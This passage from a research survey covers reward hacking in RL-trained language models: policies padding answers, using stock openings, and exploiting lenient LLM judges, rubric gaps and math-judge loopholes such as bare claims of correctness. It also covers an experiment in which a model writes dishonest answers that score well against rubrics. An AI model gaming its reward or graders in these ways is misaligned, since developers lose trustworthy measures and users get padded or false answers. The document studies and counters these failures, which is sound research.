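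Human ratings give some support for MindEval as a measure. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate conversations from three models. Their judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ranked two models' conversations with the same patient in the same order as the psychologists' average about 67% of the time. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of the others 59% to 68% of the time, so the judge did about as well as another psychologist would have, on a task where psychologists often disagree. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too easy to work with, because the patients shared openly and accepted suggestions at once. A counseling policy that does well with such patients might do worse with someone reluctant to talk.

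The evidence for the story scores is weaker, because the researchers didn't repeat EQ-Bench with other judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 from language models. Human readers rated the two sets about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. An LLM judge gave every model-written story a perfect 5 for creativity. Among the human stories, its creativity ratings correlated only weakly with the readers' ratings (0.23), and its surprise ratings didn't correlate at all.

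EQ-Bench uses a finer scale and more specific criteria, and its judge did score the two policies differently. It is unclear whether readers would also prefer the Dynalize stories. Part of the improvement is probably real, because some of the faults on the story list, such as random foreign characters mid-sentence, are bad by anyone's standard.

### The habits the penalties targeted

GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for stories. These are some of them, with the training step at which each joined the list:

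| Step | Counseling | Step | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Telling people what they have realised before they say so | 10 | Dramatic dialogue that contradicts itself |
| 30 | Restating the person's words at length before asking a question | 15 | Garbled text, including stray foreign characters |
| 37 | Asking two or more questions at once | 25 | Running well over 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues |
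| 47 | Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" | 40 | Raising the stakes to a planetary or cosmic scale |
| 97 | Offering a menu of options | 95 | An opponent who changes sides after one short speech |
| 152 | Putting dashes between nearly all clauses | 135 | A late twist that turns a harmful act into secret heroism |

Common habits such as filler openings, stacked questions and premature insights became much rarer once they were penalized, but they persisted at low rates to the end of the run, and their penalties stayed active. Some rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system dropped their penalties. It also dropped a story penalty for excessive length, but had to restore it at step 45.

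The researchers also tested both final counseling policies on 1,000 new conversations, using the full list of 20 faults. Over 90% of the replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one fault, and the average was more than four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was under two. Part of this difference is expected, because the Dynalize policy was trained against the same list and the same judge. The policy trained without penalties had never been exposed to the list, so it is more informative that its average almost tripled over the run.

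Without penalties, the share of counseling replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew the same way under Dynalize until a penalty targeted such openings. In story writing, the policy trained without penalties converged on a single theme, and by the end of training nearly all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Habits also spread to the reasoning the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model never scores that reasoning. In the run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. A likely cause is that GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring rollout, including the reasoning.

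Published examples illustrate the difference in counseling. In one, a person who had tried to stay calm about someone's annoying habits admitted that the irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained without penalties began with "Okay", went back over the whole week, asked for one thing to try that morning and then suggested three. The Dynalize policy asked what had happened in the moment. In another example, a person described meeting their wife after a dental appointment and having ice cream. The first policy asked what she had been like "on that first date", which nobody had mentioned. The Dynalize policy asked a more sensible question, whether the place was special or the outing spontaneous, though it still offered two options.

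The story-writing policy got around a precaution taken when the reward model was built. In the Reddit data, the longer story was the more popular one in about 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, and left out stories of more than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The policy still learned to write stories of 2,000 words or more. The reward model had not been trained on stories that long, so its scores for them were extrapolations.

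Some of these faults were already in GLM 5.2's instructions, which listed typical examples of reward hacking, including padding, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure. A developer could have written penalties for those from the start. The list of story faults is better evidence that GLM 5.2 can find faults on its own, because the instructions don't mention sudden conversions or secret heroism.

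The duplicate check also missed some overlapping penalties. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or how an exercise works. A reply with one such explanation could lose half a point for each of those penalties active at the time, which is the double counting that the check was meant to prevent.

A fault has to spread before the system can penalise it. Suppose 1% of rollouts have a fault, spread evenly across prompts. A sample of 32 has about a 4% chance of containing it in two different groups, so the evidence would take around 25 cycles, or 125 training steps, to appear on average. That delay may be acceptable for a stock phrase, but it makes the system a poor safeguard against a rare and dangerous reply to someone in crisis. MindEval wouldn't reveal such a fault either, because it leaves out conversations about imminent self-harm.

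The judge's checks also use compute throughout training. At 512 rollouts per step, a 200-step run takes about 100,000 judge calls, compared with 40 rounds of proposals.

### Training on longer conversations

A reward model that scores one reply at a time has little chance to penalize repetition across replies. If the policy had to continue its own conversations, the reward model's input would include five replies in a row beginning with "Okay", and it might give the fifth a lower score. Baldo and colleagues tested this in counseling, with another language model playing the patient. The policy wrote up to four replies per rollout. The reward model scored each reply in context, and the rollout's score was the average.

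It didn't prevent reward hacking. Without penalties, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, whereas with Dynalize the MindEval score stayed high. GLM 5.2 wrote 13 penalties in this run, some of them for the same habits as before, such as stacked questions and either-or choices.

The penalties were weakest against faults that appeared in every reply. Each distinct fault took 0.5 points off a rollout once, however many replies had it, while the reward model's scores were averaged across replies. Suppose a habit adds 0.6 points to a reply's score. If one of four replies has it, the average rises by 0.15, which is less than the penalty. If all four have it, the average rises by 0.6, and the rollout gains 0.1 points overall. The penalty therefore discourages occasional use more than constant use, although constant use is the larger problem. Deducting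 points for every faulty reply and averaging the deductions would remove this asymmetry.

### Retraining the reward model on the same faults

A list of faults and thousands of rollouts that show them could also be used to train a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues compared this older remedy with penalties in the counseling task.

The researchers built new preference pairs from rollouts saved during training. The preferred reply in each pair triggered none of the penalties and had a reward-model score above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model, and trained a new one on the combined data.

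The new model's accuracy on the reward-model test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one, so the extra data evidently did no general harm. But if few of the test pairs contain the listed faults, accuracy would stay about the same whether or not the model had learned to penalize them.

During training on the new reward model, MindEval again rose at first and then fell as the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again produced a better policy than using the new reward model alone.

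GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties in this last run. The researchers describe them as mostly different from the original 20 and conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits after each correction. Several are new, including penalties for replies consisting only of "Night." or "Talk soon." and for asking how an exercise felt before the person had tried it. But at least six closely resemble faults on the first list, so retraining left some of the faults it was supposed to remove. These include restating what the person said, explaining the clinical rationale and offering a choice of answers. "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title on both lists.

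The very short replies may be a side effect of the new pairs. Many of the original penalties punish length, so the reply without penalties was probably often the shorter one, and the reward model could have learned to favor brevity. A written penalty for stacked questions can't teach a preference for brevity because it specifies the fault to penalize.

The preference labels for the new pairs came from the judge's verdicts and the old reward model's scores, not from people, so any bias of the old model that nobody had listed could carry over. The experiment compares two uses of the same verdicts. One builds them into the reward model's weights before training. The other subtracts penalties based on them from each reward during training, while the list of penalties keeps changing, and this did better. A run that applied all 20 of the final penalties from the first step of training would show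 how much of the advantage came from updating the list.

Retraining may also work better with more rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Each round consisted of collecting preferences on the latest policy's answers, training a reward model and training a policy. Reward hacking generally decreased from round to round, and combining the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large models, but the results suggest that one round is a weak test of retraining.

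*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests another way to toughen reward models, which is to train them on deliberately altered answers and penalise them whenever an alteration raises the score. The alterations included inserting an unrelated sentence, scrambling characters and swapping in tokens chosen to fool the model. Combining several methods reduced reward hacking and produced better policies, which is good evidence that retraining is still worth pursuing. But stacked questions and stock reassurance are fluent and on topic, so a model that resists scrambled text might still overrate them.

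Penalties have a practical advantage in any case, because the new reward model in this experiment also required a fresh policy run.

### The case for keeping a preference model

Baldo and colleagues argue against replacing the reward model with a written rubric for good counseling, even though a judge that can apply 20 written penalties could also apply a rubric. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a model trained on human choices can pick up qualities that are hard to name. In Dynalize, the reward model defines what is good, and the written penalties only correct its mistakes.

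*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is cited as evidence that rubrics are difficult even for experts. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model replies to mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the acceptable minimum. They agreed least on replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with coherent but conflicting views of good care, one that prioritized safety and another that prioritized keeping the person engaged.

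This finding also counts against preference models. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging expert labels hides real disagreements, and a reward model trained on psychologists' choices hides them in much the same way. With a rubric, a developer would at least have to state which view of care the policy should follow.

LitBench offers more direct support. Its trained reward models agreed with Reddit readers' preferences on 78% of story pairs, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer judges may now match the reward models, and upvotes are a rough measure of quality, but the reward models predicted readers' choices better despite being far smaller. The policy still filled its stories with galaxies despite the preference model's accuracy on human stories, so the evidence supports using a preference model together with written penalties.

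Combining two kinds of reward can make both harder to exploit. StitchCUDA, a system by Chen and colleagues for writing GPU code, pairs rubric scores with rewards from running the code. Code that only looks good under the rubric gains nothing if it fails when run.

Dynalize's results don't show how well the same cycle would work when the main score also comes from an LLM judge, whose blind spots the proposer might share. *CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tests a related method with a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. At each step, the judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1 and approved by two other models. If the policy's answer seems to meet a criterion only on the surface, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference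 in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

CARE's added rules are vetoes. An answer that breaks one gets a reward of 0, however many other criteria it meets, so a trick that breaks a rule can't gain more reward than it loses, as it can under a half-point deduction. In training runs of 300 steps, CARE was the only method tested whose answers kept improving relative to GPT-4.1's throughout. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one false alarm removes a good answer's entire reward. And it needs a score that can't fall below zero. A preference model's score can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by zero would raise it, rewarding the answer for breaking the rule.

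## What a rubric leaves out: medical and science answers

A policy trained on a written rubric can earn points for bad answers because the judge makes a mistake or because the rubric omits something. On the bicarbonate question, the judge might mistakenly credit an answer for explaining why the first dose is only partial when it doesn't. The judge might also apply every criterion correctly to an answer that recommends a harmful second drug, because no criterion covers other drugs. A better judge would catch the first error, but would give the second answer the same score unless the rubric changed.

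In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published by Scale AI in May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured judging errors separately from gaps in the rubric. They first compared the training judge with stronger judges using the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judging. They then had the strong judges compare answers with and without the rubric, which showed what the rubric left out.

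### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in both medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The two runs in each subject differed only in the judge. The 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions each had a rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models.

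A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward. On the untrained policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it mostly erred by being too lenient. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of verdicts and rejected one that the panel credited in 4.4%.

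To see how far training exploited this leniency, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test questions in each subject every 25 training steps. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

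$w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all test questions, that the judge newly credits at check $t$, and $B_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the 3 and one of the 1s. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
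|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Late in the weak-judge medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel model considered met. This figure is conservative because it excludes any credit for a criterion that even one panel model considered met. The share can rise because false credit grows or because real improvement slows, and both seem to have happened. The panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising.

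The larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Results were similar on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

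The panel can be wrong, so the researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 criterion verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge scored 80, about the same as the panel models (79 to 81), while the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. That small difference is a poor guide to the gap in exploitation rates, perhaps because the answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against either judge. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers could badly underestimate how much a model will learn to exploit it during training.

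### Three recurring errors

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on the structural cause of each one, and the researchers grouped those sentences into three kinds of error.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer might apply the bicarbonate formula without showing the steps and still get credit for a criterion that requires both. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

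The judge prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating that instruction may not help much. Splitting compound criteria would probably work better, but it would lengthen the list. Longer lists made Liao and colleagues' judges more lenient, although in this study grading each criterion in its own call changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

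GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge had been fooled. The grouping therefore can't reveal cases where the training judge was right and the panel was wrong.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to tell, without using a judge, when training had stopped helping. They call their measure the self-internalization gap.

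The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and with the question alone:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x, C)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability for answer $y$, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $x$ is the question and $C$ is the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its prompt. A gap of −0.29 means that a typical token is about 75% as probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it.

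That is a demanding target. With the medical rubric in its prompt, even the untrained policy earned 75% of the available credit from the panel. Without the rubric, it earned 25% before training and at most 38% during the weak-judge run.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

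The gap doesn't show what a rubric omits, though. It compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can keep shrinking as the policy gets better at following a bad rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept shrinking until the end, and by then the answers had become worse in ways the rubric barely covered.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The researchers compared the final policy from that run with the untrained model on 500 medical questions. When the panel of three models judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 questions. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and the untrained model won without it.

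For the rubric-free comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | RubricHub, untrained | RubricHub, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
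| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness improved at the expense of almost everything else. On the RubricHub questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The drop in factual correctness may be due more to longer answers than to worse medical knowledge. Under the rating instructions, an answer with one or two false claims gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3, no matter how many true claims it makes. An answer three times as long with the same error rate therefore gets a lower score. The panel was also instructed to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it builds some of the preference for the untrained model into the test. No human readers compared the two models' answers.

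*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study of the same problem, gives partial support. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had two other models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, again without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science the judges disagreed, preferring the untrained model in 1% and 90% of pairs. For creative writing, both strongly preferred the trained model. The reversal is therefore fairly well established for medicine but much less so elsewhere.

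### What the points were for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
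|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Scores for safety disclaimers rose most, as you'd expect if the policy had learned to add a stock warning to its answers. Only the scores for avoiding named faults fell.

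*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one rubric from the collection that shows this imbalance. The rubric is for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. Of the 16 criteria, one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Two others call for a brief answer that sticks to the age range. A policy that writes the brief answer loses more points than it gains.

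A rubric writer can turn each fact in a reference answer into a criterion, but nobody can list in advance every way an answer might mislead or ramble. This is a reason to add penalties for faults as they appear, and Baldo and colleagues' counseling and story experiments show that such penalties can help.

The Scale AI data don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Across checkpoints, answers to the same question that met more presence criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Many things change together during training, none of the runs used a rubric with a different balance, and each setting had only one run. Mahmoud and colleagues list reweighting the criteria and adding targeted penalties as future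 experiments.

### Testing whether penalties are enough

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a standard rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Those last two changes are no bigger than noise, since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains by naming relevant items without discussing them and loses almost nothing by leaving out the key recommendation.

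In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues ran the missing training experiments on the same medical questions and 7-billion-parameter policy. They used a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One run added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct. Another run raised the weights of the existing criteria about faults. GPT-5.4, without a rubric, then compared each trained policy's answers with the untrained model's.

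| Training reward | Preferred to untrained model | Rubric coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on faults | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

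Neither change to the rubric did much, probably in part because the new criteria carried too little weight. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so if all have equal weight, an answer that fails both new ones loses about 6% of the total score. Padding that happens to meet three other criteria gains more than that. The new criteria were also vague. "Every part is needed" gives a judge much less specific guidance than Baldo and colleagues' penalty for asking two questions at once.

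The reward in the last row makes padding expensive however much else it earns. A model splits the answer into units of roughly one sentence. Each unit counts only if it's factually correct and helps to meet some criterion, and sentences that repeat each other have to share the credit. Precision $P$ is the fraction of units that count, and coverage $R$ is the ordinary rubric score. In the version shown, the reward is their harmonic mean:

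$$r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If an answer covers 80% of the rubric and half its sentences count, its reward is 0.62. If the policy doubles the answer's length with filler, precision drops from 50% to 25% and the reward drops to 0.38. The standard reward would be 0.8 for both answers.

In one published example, both policies were asked whether allergies can cause coughing. The policy trained with precision answered once. The policy trained on coverage alone signed off as "Qwen", started a new section, and did this twice more before it reached the length limit. It recommended the same three antihistamines four times.

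The 68% calls for some caution because the reward trains for correctness and concision, and the comparison prompt, which Ryu and colleagues took from the Scale AI study, stresses the same qualities. A different prompt gave an even higher preference, 84.8%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that wording. The precise answers still scored slightly below the untrained model's on factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90). Because a sentence counts as necessary only if it serves the rubric, useful advice that the rubric's writers forgot now lowers the score. This reward fixes padding and some errors, but it makes the policy depend even more on the rubric being complete.

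*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the criteria. In its experiments, training on the usual weighted sum raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on separate criteria from physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

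The researchers then changed how the judge combined the criteria, but not their wording. The physician score recovered to 34.9 when the judge gave credit for a group of criteria only if all of them were met, and to 36.7 when it gave a single overall score for the whole list. The second result is in line with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that overall scores train better policies than summed ones. Reweighting the criteria (25.3) and halving the response limit (27.1) had almost no effect.

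Their own method rewrites the groups and ends each one with a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care. As with CARE's vetoes, the answer can't regain that credit by meeting the group's other criteria. The method scored 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Every version stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1, so addition can't be the whole explanation. The groups are still summed, but overall scoring also left most of the loss in place. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe are a plausible cause of the rest.

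### Hiding part of the rubric

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tried Rubric Dropout, a remedy that needs no new criteria. It removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary doesn't always get credit for being "well organized", because that criterion is sometimes missing. The method drops the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question, so GRPO can still compare them, and it always keeps at least three criteria.

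On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers the update favors. If each criterion disappears with probability $f$, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor $1 - f$, and dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes that. What changes is the noise. Before that division, the variance of answer $i$'s lead is

$$f(1 - f) \sum_k w_k^2 \, \delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria hidden, the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. Learning from narrow advantages therefore becomes less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their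 results.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger reference judge. It graded answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, against those benchmarks' own rubrics. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, about half hidden |
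|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score in training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average reference score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden. The peak scores with and without dropout are close, so a developer who checks the policy with a stronger judge and stops early would get most of the benefit without dropout. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave an average score of 27.7%, slightly below the run with the full rubric, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

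Nearly every result comes from a single run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden was run twice, and it averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% with the full rubric. The 3-point difference between the two runs is larger than the 2-point gain for the bigger medical model, so that gain may be due to chance. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

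Many rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria both reward a mention of ligament laxity and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides all the criteria in a group together. It raised the average reference score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at the largest size.

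Dropout can weaken a shortcut that depends on a few criteria, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. It also hides the few criteria about faults as often as it hides the others. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric, so it's unknown whether dropout would change the preference that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

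A rubric can reward a fault, which is worse than omitting it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question demands the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that no figure is available. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

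Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 also checked its own answer against a list of what the evidence allowed. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

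On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Seven of the eleven models did worse than a crude rubric that simply rewarded decisive, well-cited answers, which failed 64% of the time. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make. Rubrics built from the lists of permitted claims never failed on these questions, but this was partly guaranteed because the same lists were also used to define what counted as dishonest.

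Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures from 16 to 10 of the 45 for Opus 5, and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. For the same 45 rubrics and attacks, the count was 15 failures with Opus 5 as the checker, 30 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 with GPT-5.6-sol.

These attacks came from a capable model that could read the rubric and was told to exploit it. A policy in training doesn't see the rubric, and Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy. They did run a small test without an attacker. A model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard questions, and they used the rubric to pick the best answer to each. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the pick was honest every time. None of the answers to the other five questions were honest. GRPO would have the same problem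 on such questions, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes.

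## What happens after one loophole is closed: math judges

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes, so a flaw in the judge does no harm in training if no answer triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin used this to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026). They then blocked some of the flaws to see what the policy would exploit instead.

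Their judges have a narrower job than a rubric judge. Each compares the policy's answer to a math problem with a reference answer and returns yes or no. Many such judges still accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone symbol, a bare claim that the answer is correct, or a stock phrase that introduces a solution, with nothing after it.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the result the pattern's exposure. Counted per training step, it is

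$$\text{exposure}_f = N \cdot \hat{p}_f \cdot \text{FPR}_f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in a step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of pattern $f$, and $\text{FPR}_f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect per step at the start of training. Take two invented patterns:

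| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Bare claim of correctness | 3% | 40% | 3.1 |

In training, the bare claim earns more than three times as many rewards per step as the lone symbol. Each reward makes the policy produce the bare claim more often, so it will probably dominate the policy's outputs first, even though the lone symbol looks like the judge's worst flaw when the judge is tested alone.

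### Which flaw the policy exploited first

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, 13 of which came from the math-judge study *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). A policy of this size almost never produces such patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of them, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 19.

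Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the policy before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This kept the patterns the policy tended to produce independent of the judge's weaknesses.

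The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Three were controls with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of answers that fit it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

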